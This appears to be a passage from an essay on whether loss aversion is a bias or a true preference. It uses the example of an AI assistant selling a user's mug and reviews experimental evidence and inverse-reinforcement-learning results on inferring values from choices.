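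In *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021) offer a different explanation of the equal ratings. In an earlier study by Berman and Mellers, only 17 percent of 151 participants felt neutral before anything happened, though researchers often assume that people do. On a scale from −5 to 5, they averaged 1.34 before considering the $200 gamble, and they expected to feel 4.26 after winning and −3.54 after losing. The gain looks stronger when measured from zero, but relative to how they felt at the start, winning would raise their mood by 2.92 points and losing would lower it by 4.88.

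The starting mood can reverse the result. Mellers and colleagues asked people to imagine a salary or a commute, and then a change for better or worse. They also asked separate groups which change would cause the stronger emotion.

| Imagined starting point and change | Fall in rating after the loss | Rise in rating after the gain | Said the loss would be more intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 salary, $10,000 less or more | 3.88 | 1.56 | 75% |
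| $20,000 salary, $10,000 less or more | 1.49 | 4.55 | 63% |
| 20-minute commute, 20 minutes longer or shorter | 4.24 | 2.22 | 58% |
| 40-minute commute, 20 minutes longer or shorter | 2.02 | 3.74 | 82% |

People who started from a pleasant situation expected to react more to a loss, and people who started from an unpleasant one expected to react more to a gain. Mellers and Yin (2023) later used the same idea in *Reference Point Theory* to explain why some people take risks that others avoid. The idea implies that Ana would suffer more from losing the mug if she was content beforehand.

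The salary figures should make us cautious, though. It is hard to believe that someone living on $20,000 would mind losing half of it only a third as much as she would enjoy a $10,000 raise. The reason may be that people who already rate their situation as bad can't go much lower on the scale. Mellers and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the average ratings stayed away from the ends, but some individuals may have reached the bottom.

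The choice of scale probably does not explain the results of Kermer and colleagues. They subtracted each person's starting mood, and participants rated their predicted and actual feelings on the same scale, which was sensitive enough to show loss aversion in the predictions.

### Falls in income and output

The strongest evidence that real losses hurt more than gains please comes from surveys that follow people for years. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013) used data on 28,723 people in Germany from 2001 to 2009 and 20,570 in Britain from 1998 to 2007. They compared yearly changes in each person's household income with changes in that person's well-being. They used a logarithmic scale for income, so that the smaller benefit of an extra euro to a richer household would not look like loss aversion, and controlled for changes in health, employment, marriage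 and other circumstances.

In Germany, a one-unit increase in log income, which multiplies income by about 2.7, was associated with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.05 standard deviations, and an equal decrease was associated with a fall of 0.11. These changes are only about 0.1 and 0.2 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. In Britain, where the survey measured psychological distress, a one-unit decrease was associated with a rise in distress of 0.03 standard deviations, and increases had no significant effect once the researchers added controls.

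The German ratio of about 2 matches the usual estimate of loss aversion in choices, but it holds only for very large changes. Because the estimates include a small drop in satisfaction for any fall in income, however slight, a fall of about 10 percent has more than four times the effect of a rise of the same size. The figure of 2 therefore doesn't apply to all losses.

De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2017), in *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth*, found a similar pattern for whole economies. They used a survey of more than 150 countries, four decades of data from 15 European countries, and responses from 2.3 million Americans, and estimated the effects of growth and decline separately in each data set. Life satisfaction and daily emotions were more than twice as sensitive to a shrinking economy as to a growing one.

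Boyce and colleagues present their results as evidence that loss aversion is not only a forecasting error. Forecasting error may still be part of the explanation, because they measured what people felt but not what those people had expected to feel. A pay cut could hurt twice as much as a raise pleases and still hurt less than the worker feared. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Kermer and colleagues. Also, people's reactions to a coin toss for $3 are a poor guide to how they would feel about losing a large part of their income.

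Neither kind of evidence applies easily to Ana. Someone whose income falls may have to move house or give up plans, and may worry about what comes next. A recession also frightens people who have not lost anything yet. Some of the extra unhappiness could come from these disruptions and fears rather than from having less than before. Ana loses one mug, knows exactly what she gets for it, and can go on living as she did.

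### Feelings about giving up an owned object

Mellers and colleagues came closest to studying feelings about objects, using three experimental markets. They gave some participants a bag of candy or a packet of pens, asked for the lowest price they would accept, and had them rate how they would feel about selling at that price and at prices up to $3 higher or lower. Potential buyers gave similar ratings.

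Sellers expected to feel good about selling at their own asking price. A price below it lowered their ratings more than a price the same amount above it raised them. This is loss aversion about the terms of a deal, which is different from the pain of parting with an object. Participants gave their ratings before any exchange, so the ratings may contain the same forecasting errors as the predictions about gambles.

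The markets also give a reason to doubt that high asking prices measure pain at all. The pens cost $11.99, but the experimenters told one group of participants that they cost $5.95 and another that they cost $19.95. Sellers in the first group asked $6.20 on average, and sellers in the second asked $14.98. They probably did not want to accept what looked like a bad deal. It is unlikely that a higher stated price made people more than twice as attached to the same pens. Reluctance to accept a bad deal could also explain some of Ana's extra $5, except that the example assumes her values are her own and not guesses about the market.

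There is better evidence that the way people code an outcome can change how it feels. *Distinguishing Gains from Nonlosses and Losses from Nongains* (2000) compares losing something with failing to gain it, and reports that the loss felt worse, both when people imagined it and when it happened. An owner who sells a mug and a chooser who takes cash instead of one differ in much the same way, since only the owner gives up something they already had. The pain of a loss also depends on what people compare it with. In eight experiments with 4,999 participants, *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* found that comparisons changed people's feelings about bad outcomes more than about good ones.

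None of these studies measured how owners felt after giving up something they had meant to keep. An experiment could do so by giving people mugs to use for a few weeks, asking how they would feel about a sale, then buying back some of the mugs at random and recording the owners' moods over the following days. It would also need a comparison group that received the same money but had never owned a mug, to separate the pain of losing a mug from the ordinary effect of not having one. Without such an experiment, any figure for the pain of losing a mug is an extrapolation.

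### How much of Ana's $5 is felt?

Let h be the share of Ana's extra $5 that she would really feel if the assistant sold the mug. Selling brings her $7 and costs her a mug worth $5 plus a feeling as bad as losing 5h dollars. The change in her welfare is therefore

7 − 5 − 5h = 2 − 5h dollars.

This is zero when h is 0.4, so the assistant should sell the mug if she would feel less than $2 of the extra weight, which is 40 percent of it, and keep the mug if she would feel more. More generally, the lowest price that leaves her no worse off is 5 + 5h dollars. When h is 0, the assistant accepts anything above $5, as on the bias view, and when h is 1, it holds out for $10, as on the preference view.

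We can roughly compare this with evidence on how strongly people react to experienced losses relative to experienced gains. Ana's λ is 2, so if losses felt 1.4 times as strong as gains, 40 percent of the extra weight would be real.

| Evidence | Strength of experienced losses relative to gains | Implied h | Effect of selling for $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gambles | About 1 (no difference found) | 0 | Gain of $2 |
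| Investment returns | 1.2 | 0.2 | Gain of $1 |
| Large changes in income, Germany | About 2 | About 1 | Loss of about $3 |
| National economic growth and decline | More than 2 | More than 1 | Loss of more than $3 |

Selling a mug for $7 is more like the small gambles than like a recession, because both the sale and the gambles involve a few dollars, an immediate consolation and no threat to anyone's way of life. That suggests h is below 0.4 for an ordinary mug, which makes a modest case for selling. The case would be weaker for a mug Ana had used every day for ten years, because nobody has shown that people overestimate the pain of losing such things as much as they overestimate the pain of losing $3.

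The cutoff also depends on how we model her feelings. Kőszegi and Rabin's model also includes the pleasure of getting unexpected money. If she would really feel a share h of both this pleasure and the pain of the loss, selling gives her 7 + 7h − 15h, compared with 5 for keeping the mug. The two options are equal when h is 0.25, so the assistant should sell in fewer cases.

The calculation settles the question only for someone who thinks welfare consists of felt experience. A desire theorist could accept that h is 0.1 and still tell the assistant to keep the mug, because Ana wants it for reasons unrelated to how she would feel.

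### Brief pain and lasting pain

We cannot get h from a single rating, because how much a feeling lowers welfare depends on how long it lasts as well as how strong it is. The mug's $5 value covers all the mornings on which Ana would use it, so the pain of losing it must be counted over the whole time she would feel it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's method does this by adding up the feeling at each moment.

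Suppose the first day without the mug would be as unpleasant for Ana as losing $1. If she forgets about it overnight, h is 0.2 and the assistant should sell. If the feeling halves each day, the total is $1 + $0.50 + $0.25 and so on, or $2, and h is exactly 0.4. If the feeling fades by a fifth each day, the total is $5, h is 1, and the sale leaves her $3 worse off. An assistant that asked about her mood only on the first day would get the same answer in all three cases.

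People are also bad at predicting how long a feeling will last, as Wilson and Gilbert's impact bias implies. Ana might be right that handing over the mug would sting but wrong that it would bother her for a week. Kermer and colleagues followed their participants for no more than about ten minutes after the result, so their experiments did not measure feelings that return days later, such as when someone reaches for a mug that is no longer there.

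But lasting feelings are easy to count twice. If Ana misses the mug every morning because her other cups are too small, she is missing its usefulness, which the $5 already covers. Only unhappiness beyond that belongs in h. A brief pang when the buyer takes the mug isn't counted twice, because it is unrelated to the mug's usefulness.

Dread before a sale should also count, even if it rests on a bad forecast. If Ana spent three days worrying about a loss that turned out not to matter, those days would still have been unpleasant. An assistant that sold the mug immediately would spare her the worry, but it would also take away her chance to object.

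Some of these quantities will always depend on judgment. Bernheim points out that we can't tell from ratings of momentary happiness how to weigh one moment against another, so somebody has to decide whether ten slightly unpleasant days are worse than one very unpleasant day. Memory is not a reliable way to decide, because people looking back on a painful episode tend to neglect how long it lasted. To learn how Ana reacts to losing things, the assistant would do better to ask her briefly on several ordinary days after a sale than to ask her a month later how bad it was.

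## Whether people stand by the difference after reflection or experience

Ana's assistant could also show her both prices, $5 for a mug she holds for trade and $10 for one she means to keep, and ask whether she wants them to stay different. Many people on both sides would accept her considered answer. Those who think the extra $5 is a bias expect her to drop it once she notices it, and those who think it is a preference expect her to keep it. Someone with an objective theory of value, like Nebel, would treat her answer only as evidence, because people can stand by unreasonable preferences.

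### Considered judgment as a target

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state that moral judgments reach after careful thought. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, extend the idea to everyday decisions and propose that algorithms should help people get there. They write a person's error as

ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X),

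where X covers her preferences and circumstances, D(X) is what she actually chooses, and D*(X) is what she would choose if she had all the information she could feasibly get at the time, understood it and thought it through. Economists who simply defer to choices assume that ε is close to zero. Those who favor nudges, such as enrolling workers in a savings plan by default, assume that nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Ludwig and colleagues want tools that allow for error without assuming that it is the same for everyone.

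Their standard doesn't require Ana to foresee the future. If she sells the mug for $7 and a collector offers $50 for it the next day, her decision could still have been right. She doesn't have to do all the thinking herself either, so an assistant could try to work out what she would decide. But Ludwig and colleagues think current theories are too vague for an algorithm to infer this from behavior. One of their examples is the finding that people treat losses and gains differently, which gives a direction but no exact formula.

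One proposed test of whether people have reached reflective equilibrium is to give a small random sample of users new suggestions, persuasive messages and framings of the decision. If a user's choice doesn't change, we might in some circumstances assume that it reflects her considered judgment. The test's proponents call it imperfect.

Reframing is a poor test for Ana. Suppose the assistant asks her to think of the mug as something to trade, and her price falls from $10 to $5. By the stability test, $10 was not a considered judgment. But on the preference view, her price should fall, because she no longer intends to keep the mug and so has less to lose. It would be fairer to give her new information, such as that people who lose small sums usually feel better than they expected, and see whether she still asks $10. Even then, she might pass the test out of stubbornness, without considering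 what she was told.

Asking Ana about the two prices together is therefore better than checking whether each one stays the same. She could answer in several ways.

| Ana's decision | Price if she means to keep the mug | Price if she holds it for trade | What the assistant does with a $7 offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both prices alone | $10 | $5 | Declines if she means to keep the mug, sells if she holds it for trade |
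| Lowers the higher price | $5 | $5 | Sells in both cases |
| Raises the lower price | $10 | $10 | Declines in both cases |
| Settles on a price in between | $8 | $8 | Declines in both cases |

We can't tell from people's conflicting choices alone which one they would stand by. In a study that Ludwig and colleagues discuss, 85 percent of students said they would spend the last $1 million on a failing aircraft project. Most students declined when the question didn't mention the money already spent. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the first group made an error. They may well be right about sunk costs, but to learn what the students themselves thought, someone would have had to show them both answers.

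### When people see their own inconsistencies

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that test whether people consider their inconsistent choices to be mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran one with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They first offered each person six rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C". The rules people adopted determined some of their choices, for real money. About 85 percent adopted each rule. Only about 10 percent adopted the opposite rules, which the researchers included to catch people who would agree to anything.

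People who adopted a rule later broke it about as often as people who didn't adopt it. The researchers then showed those who had adopted a rule each conflict between it and their lottery choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged.

| Rule the person had adopted and broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
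| All six rules together | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Consistency (make the same choice every time) | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity (don't choose in a circle) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (ignore what both options share) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the six rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

A few people made other changes, so the rows don't add up to 100 percent. Most people wanted to be consistent when the same choice came up twice, and a defender of correction thinks Ana violates this kind of consistency. But the lotteries were identical, whereas Ana can point to a difference in her plans for the mug.

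The results for independence are harder to interpret. In a shorter online version of the experiment, people who had adopted independence as a rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it 31 percent of the time. People who had adopted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that one exactly as often, so some of them may have been following whatever rule they saw on the screen. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it (36 percent against 17 percent), while those with above-average scores were about evenly divided. We would expect the reverse if changing one's choices to fit the rule were a sign of careful thought.

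Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided this problem by not mentioning any rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same options in several ways. They then showed the students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different answers. For comparison, they also included pairs of choices that agreed.

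The 237 students who took part in both sessions, two to four weeks apart, made conflicting pairs of answers agree 46 percent of the time. They changed pairs that already agreed only 1.9 percent of the time, so they were not just changing answers because someone had asked. By the end of the second session, their conflicts had fallen from 22.4 percent of the possible number to 8.4 percent.

One kind of conflict did not become less common. Some students chose differently at a later stage of an investment depending on whether they had passed up a safe option earlier, and the rate of this conflict was 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the safe payoff may have served as a reference point. If so, some people stand by a form of reference dependence even after repeated reconsideration. But the simple model they tried predicted that passing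 up the safe payoff would make people more willing to take risks, and the students shifted toward and away from risk about equally often.

Benjamin and colleagues leave loss aversion for later work, but some of the earlier experiments they review come closer to it, using problems that describe the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Asking people to write down their reasons removed the effect of the description in one experiment but only reduced it in three later ones. When two other studies showed people both descriptions at once, the share who chose the risky option was between the shares for each description alone. The German students who rated health states for Richelshagen and colleagues also tended to settle between the corrected and uncorrected values. If Ana did the same, she might ask $7 or $8, and the assistant would have little or no reason to accept the $7 offer.

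People may also stand by what they have after seeing a better deal. In interviews that Benjamin and colleagues mention, Zhang and Abaluck helped people with Medicare drug insurance find the cheapest plan. Few wanted to switch. Some were satisfied enough with their current plan and feared that a new one would be worse in some way they hadn't foreseen. That worry is sensible for insurance, but it gives Ana little reason to refuse $7, since money has no hidden terms.

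### Two prices side by side

None of these experiments asked people to reconsider what they would charge for something they owned. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) reports a New Zealand survey that obtained buying and selling values from the same people, but for road safety. Interviewers asked people to imagine moving house and, in one question, to choose between an area as safe as their own and one with a lower cost of living but a 20 percent higher risk of death or injury on the roads. They adjusted the difference in cost until they found the amount that would make up for the risk. A separate question measured what people would pay for more safety.

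The interviews lasted 45 to 50 minutes, and the first half helped people think about injuries, risks and what they could do with the money. The gap between the two values was still very large. A gap can therefore persist after some preparation, but the survey was designed to measure the two values, not to have people reconcile them.

Guria and colleagues list four explanations for such gaps, and each suggests a different result if people did see both of their values:

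- The good has no close substitute. People would keep both values, and ordinary economic theory could explain why.
- People really do care more about losses than gains. They would again keep both values, but because of how they feel about losing things.
- People have a single underlying value but answer unfamiliar questions with poor rules of thumb. More thought should bring the two values together.
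- People have no settled value and make one up when somebody asks. The values might come together, but where they met could depend on how the question was put.

Suppose someone thinks a change in risk is worth between $200 and $500. To be cautious, she might name a figure near $200 when buying and one near $500 when selling. If she later settles on $350, she may have discovered what she wanted or merely split the difference, and the two explanations are easy to confuse.

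In 2005 Plott and Zeiler reported that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared when they gave people training, practice and a chance to revise their offers. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate this. The buyers and sellers in the original experiment were also different people, so nobody had to decide whether to stand by both a buying price and a selling price.

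No published experiment appears to have shown people their own selling and buying prices for the same object and asked whether they would keep both. Researchers could easily run one. They could give each person one mug to use at home for a few weeks and an identical one to sell at the end, ask for a price for each, then show them both prices and let them change either or neither. The wording would also need care. Benjamin and colleagues regret telling students that they chose one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, because "but" hints at a mistake, and they recommend "and" instead.

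### What experienced traders have learned

Markets provide another kind of evidence, because people who trade for years have many chances to discover that their reluctance to trade costs them money. In a 2003 study, the economist John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half should have swapped. Nearly half of the dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did.

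People who are reluctant to trade may be less likely to become dealers, so in a 2011 study List randomly encouraged some people to trade more. He again found that market experience reduced the reluctance. Engelmann and Hollard reported in 2010 that after a few practice rounds in which people had to trade away what they received, they no longer favored their own item in a later test. Engelmann and Hollard think much of the reluctance comes from uncertainty about trading itself, which people overcome only if something makes them trade.

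Repeated auctions give less consistent results. Guria and colleagues describe one in which Coursey and others asked people how much they would need to be paid to taste something foul but harmless, and how much they would pay to avoid it. The gap between the two amounts shrank greatly over several rounds, mostly because people lowered the payment they demanded. Repetition had no such effect in the mug markets of Kahneman and colleagues.

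If traders lose their reluctance because they have recognized an error, that supports correction. But they might lose it because they now hold more goods for trade, and even on the preference view, giving up such goods should carry no extra weight. Average prices can't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a newcomer owns ten mugs, each with an intrinsic value of $5, and means to keep nine. With a λ of 2, she asks $10 for each of those nine and $5 for the other, or $9.50 on average. Years later, as a dealer, she asks $5.50 on average. She might still have a λ of 2 but now keep only one mug in ten, or she might still keep nine in ten but have a λ of about 1.1.

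To find out whether experience changes how dealers treat losses, we would have to look at what they charge for things they mean to keep. A card dealer could price a card from her stock and a card of equal market value from her own collection, provided that neither has sentimental value. If she asks the same for both, experience has probably changed how she treats losses, but if she asks twice as much for the one from her collection, it has only changed what she holds for trade.

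List came close to this in 2004, when he found that experienced card traders were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which people usually get in order to use. This suggests that they had learned something that carried over to other goods. But they had only just received the items and may never have planned to keep them. The forced exchanges in Engelmann and Hollard's experiment raise the same doubt, because they could have taught people not to count on keeping what they were given. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, not expecting to keep an item is enough to remove the sense of loss from trading it away.

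Even if experience did lower a dealer's λ, that would not show that her earlier reluctance was a mistake. She may have become better at judging what things are worth to her, or she may just get attached to things less easily. Her own verdict would be the best evidence. She endorses the correction if she says she used to turn down good offers for no reason, but not if she says she misses caring about her cards.

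### Why one verdict may not fit everyone

People differ even in whether they have any loss aversion to endorse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured attitudes to gains and losses in experiments on work and on exchanging goods. They found large differences between people in these attitudes and evidence against the assumption that everyone is loss averse.

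In an earlier paper, *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Goette, Graeber and colleagues, 2020), four of the same economists gave each of 1,024 people one of two objects at random. They asked people how much they wanted and liked each object, and which they would choose. On average, people favored the object they already had, and 57 percent said they would choose it. But about a quarter favored the other object on all three questions. The economists estimated that 38 percent of people were "gain-loving", meaning that they gave gains more weight than losses.

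When the same people later received different objects, those classed as loss averse were much less willing to exchange them than those classed as gain-loving, so these differences were not just noise. Goette and colleagues treat both attitudes as true preferences. Their results show that the attitudes are fairly stable, but a stable attitude can still be a mistake, as when a person always underestimates how long a journey will take.

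Gain-loving people are a useful test of whether we apply the bias view evenly. Suppose Ben owns a mug worth $5 to him and has a λ of 0.8, so he would sell it for $4 even though he meant to keep it. If he is offered $4.50, an assistant that weighs gains and losses equally has to refuse on his behalf, although he would gladly accept. Anyone who thinks Ben should be free to enjoy a swap needs to explain why Ana should not be free to dislike one.

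People may also differ in what they endorse. Two owners could both ask $10 for a mug they mean to keep, and one might be embarrassed by the difference while the other defends it. When Benjamin's students left a conflict in place, they said in 57 percent of cases that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 25 percent that some of the options were equally good to them. Only the students who gave the first reason were standing by the difference. So even if experiments showed that most people would drop the extra weight on losses, the assistant would still have to find out whether Ana is one of them.

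### A choice between choices

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that a person can settle a conflict between her choices by choosing between them. Asking Ana which price she stands by puts her in another choice situation with its own frame. Suppose she tells the assistant on a quiet Sunday to use the $5 price, but asks for $10 when a buyer is at the door. Her Sunday answer may only show how she chooses when the loss is far off, which is no reason to prefer it to the answer she gives when the loss is close.

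The same goes for their person whose preference changes between the day before and the day itself. She would have to choose between her two choices in advance, so that choice can't fairly decide whether choices made in advance deserve more trust. A further choice about which choice to trust would need support from yet another, with no natural place to stop, and the answers might conflict at every level. For their relation P*, which ranks options only where a person's choices agree, each new answer is one more choice that may disagree with the others.

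The best reply comes from Bernheim and Rangel's own rule for discarding mistaken choices. Under that rule, the assistant can trust Ana's later answer because she knew more when she gave it, without claiming that choices about choices have special authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend their participants' revised choices in this way, since the participants saw the decision rule and their own conflicting choices together for the first time. On this account, the regress ends when Ana has nothing relevant left to learn.

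This reply covers only revisions that come from learning something. When Benjamin's students made their choices consistent, they said in 46 percent of cases that they had made a mistake at first, which fits the reply well. In another 38 percent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as the students coming to understand their preferences better, but the questions may also have given them new ones.

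The assistant should therefore ask Ana why she is changing her price. If she says only that two different prices look silly next to each other, she hasn't learned anything about what the mug is worth to her.

There is mildly reassuring evidence that people's answers conflict less as they reconsider. Benjamin's students made the same first choices in the two sessions 68.1 percent of the time and the same final choices 72.2 percent of the time, so they seem to have been moving toward the same preferences in both sessions. The increase is small, and conflicts were still declining when the experiment ended. Some people might never settle. If Ana has learned everything relevant and still gives a different answer each time the assistant asks, Bernheim and Rangel's objection holds for her, and the assistant has no considered judgment to follow.

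## Whether choice data can tell a learner which view is right

If Ana's answers keep changing, her assistant could watch what she does instead. But even if it recorded every price she accepts or refuses for years and could predict her choices almost perfectly, those records would not show whether the extra $5 is a mistake. Assuming that the $5 is an error can lead to exactly the same predictions as assuming that it reflects something she cares about.

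### How a learner infers values from behavior

A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine finds behavior that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behavior and looks for the reward function behind it.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a Bayesian version. The learner starts with some idea of what the person might value and a model of how a person with given values chooses. It then updates by the rule

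P(values | choices) ∝ P(choices | values) × P(values).

The first term on the right depends on the model of choice. Most methods assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually pick the better option and slip more often when two options are close. If a mug is worth m to Ana and someone offers her p, the chance that she keeps it is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(m − p))),

where α measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random if α is 0 and almost never slips if α is large.

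Many human errors don't fit a model of random slips. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats all errors as random slips will conclude that this person values smoking, and it will correctly predict that they will smoke again.

The same thing can happen with Ana. Suppose her assistant thinks the mug is equally likely to be worth $5 or $10 to her, and sets α at 1. It then sees her refuse $7 and accept $12 for the mug, which she had meant to keep. If it assumes noisy rationality, it should be 88 percent sure that the mug is worth $10. If it assumes instead that she doubles the value of a kept good when deciding whether to sell, the same two choices should make it more than 99.9 percent sure that the mug is worth $5.

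### Two models of Ana

The mug itself is worth $5 to Ana in both the error model and the no-error model. In the error model, her decision process wrongly doubles the value of any kept good she might give up. In the no-error model, she decides without error, but avoiding the loss of a kept good is worth as much to her as the good itself, so keeping the mug is worth another $5. Under this second model, she would mind the loss just as much if her assistant made the sale.

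Let m be the intrinsic value of a good and p the price on offer. Let k be 1 if she means to keep the good and 0 if she holds it for trade. In both models, she sells when

p − m − km > 0.

A sale changes her welfare by p − m in the error model, where km is a distortion, and by p − m − km in the no-error model.

| Offer for the mug | What Ana does in both models | Effect of a sale, error model | Effect of a sale, no-error model |
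|---|---|---|---|
| $4, means to keep it | Refuses | Loses $1 | Loses $6 |
| $7, means to keep it | Refuses | Gains $2 | Loses $3 |
| $12, means to keep it | Sells | Gains $7 | Gains $2 |
| $7, holds it for trade | Sells | Gains $2 | Gains $2 |

If the assistant sells the kept mug for $7, it helps her in one model and harms her in the other. Her choices can't show which model is right, because both models give every choice the same probability. This holds even if we add random slips, since both put the same number into the noise formula. By Bayes' rule, then, no number of choices will change the assistant's odds between the models.

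Even a more inventive experiment can leave the question open, because each view can explain either result. Suppose that before Ana gets a mug, the assistant asks her to sign an instruction to sell it for $7 even if she later wants to keep it. If she signs, the extra weight she gives the loss looks like a momentary error, since she has agreed in advance to a loss she supposedly minds. But someone who thinks the loss matters to her can reply that she failed to foresee how much she would mind it. If she refuses, someone who thinks the weight is an error can reply that she counts losses double when she imagines them as well as when she faces them.

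Both replies change the original models, and we might find one of the new models far-fetched. But we can't judge that without a view about which mistakes people tend to make, and the assistant was supposed to learn this from her choices.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all her rationality and biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. They assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. Its task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

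Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. For example, Ana might want above all to get rid of her mugs, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she holds out for $10.

Some ambiguity of this kind is harmless. For example, if we double every number in a reward function, the person still ranks everything the same way. Other ambiguities disappear once the learner has watched her in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can be harmful, and watching her in more environments doesn't remove it. Using an earlier result, they show that whatever the learner does, its behavior would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function.

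Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any. In Ana's case, they would be:

- She values nothing and has a fixed habit for every situation.
- She values doing exactly what she does, so she always succeeds.
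- She hates doing exactly what she does and always picks what she hates most.

Each explanation needs only a description of Ana's behavior and a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation also has an almost equally short opposite, in which she wants the reverse of everything and plans against her own wants. A learner that favors simple explanations therefore can't even determine whether Ana likes money.

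The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that any sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture with informal support. They argue, for example, that a full account of human bias would need a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

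People work out what others want all the time and often agree, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, namely beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They leave open which assumptions a learner should have.

Ana's case is milder than the theorem suggests, because only two explanations are in dispute and they differ by $5. But it is also harder to resolve. A modest assumption, such as that people usually like money and are fairly good at getting it, would rule out all the absurd explanations but neither of her two models. Both models contain the same $5, the same doubling and the same rule for when it applies, so neither is clearly simpler. To choose between them, the assistant needs an assumption about loss aversion itself.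 Assuming that people's purposes should not change what a mug is worth favors the error model, while assuming that people who know the facts rarely misjudge what matters to them favors the other. These assumptions are the bias view and the preference view, used as inputs to the calculation.

Bernheim came to a related conclusion in economics. He imagines two economists, Norman and Norma, who agree on a formula for people's choices but disagree about which part of it measures welfare. He thinks the same disagreement can arise over a popular model of impatience, in which people give extra weight to the present. Economists often call this weight a bias and judge welfare by people's more patient long-run plans. Bernheim points out that someone could just as well hold that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people overthink the future. He wonders whether economists favor the patient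 plans because they are successful workaholics themselves and want others to be more like them.

Bernheim's point applies even after the learner has found the right formula. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for every reward function, however strange, so studying psychology might avoid the problem by ruling out all but one account of behavior. For Ana, that account could be the formula p − m − km, but it would not settle whether km is part of her welfare.

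### Learners that model biases in order to remove them

Evans and colleagues were among the first to build specific human biases into a learner. They modeled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that can make people drop their plans when a temptation is near. In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there. Her route is inefficient whichever place she prefers, so a learner that allows only for random mistakes has trouble explaining it. Their learner could infer that she preferred the cafe and gave in to temptation.

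In another example, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The learner gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe, while a version of the learner that didn't model the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues also found that several explanations often fit the same few actions. For example, the person might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed.

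To compare the learner with people, one experiment had 120 people rate explanations for routes like Alice's. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the learner makes the same judgments as an ordinary observer, but not that those judgments are correct, because the observers may share the learner's assumption that temptation leads people away from what they want. People may agree less about a woman who won't sell her mug.

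Later researchers extended this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann report that some added biases that arise when people break a plan into smaller plans. Others tried to learn the planner from data, starting with a noisily rational planner and adjusting it to fit the behavior of someone with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but it still relies on the normative assumption that people are close to rational.

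Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much such models matter, and they included loss aversion. They started from the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, and changed one part of it for each bias. For loss aversion, they replaced a reward r with

log(1 + |r|) for a gain, and −c log(1 + |r|) for a loss,

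where a higher c means more loss aversion. They then simulated people with each bias in small artificial worlds and measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward function.

A learner that treated a biased person as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored her behavior and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias helped even when the learner was wrong about its strength. Some biases made a person's preferences easier to infer than if she were perfectly rational. For example, a driver who plans far ahead may take the same route whether or not she likes speed, while a shortsighted driver who likes speed pulls out to pass. Loss aversion was the only bias in the main experiment that never made preferences easier to infer, whatever its strength.

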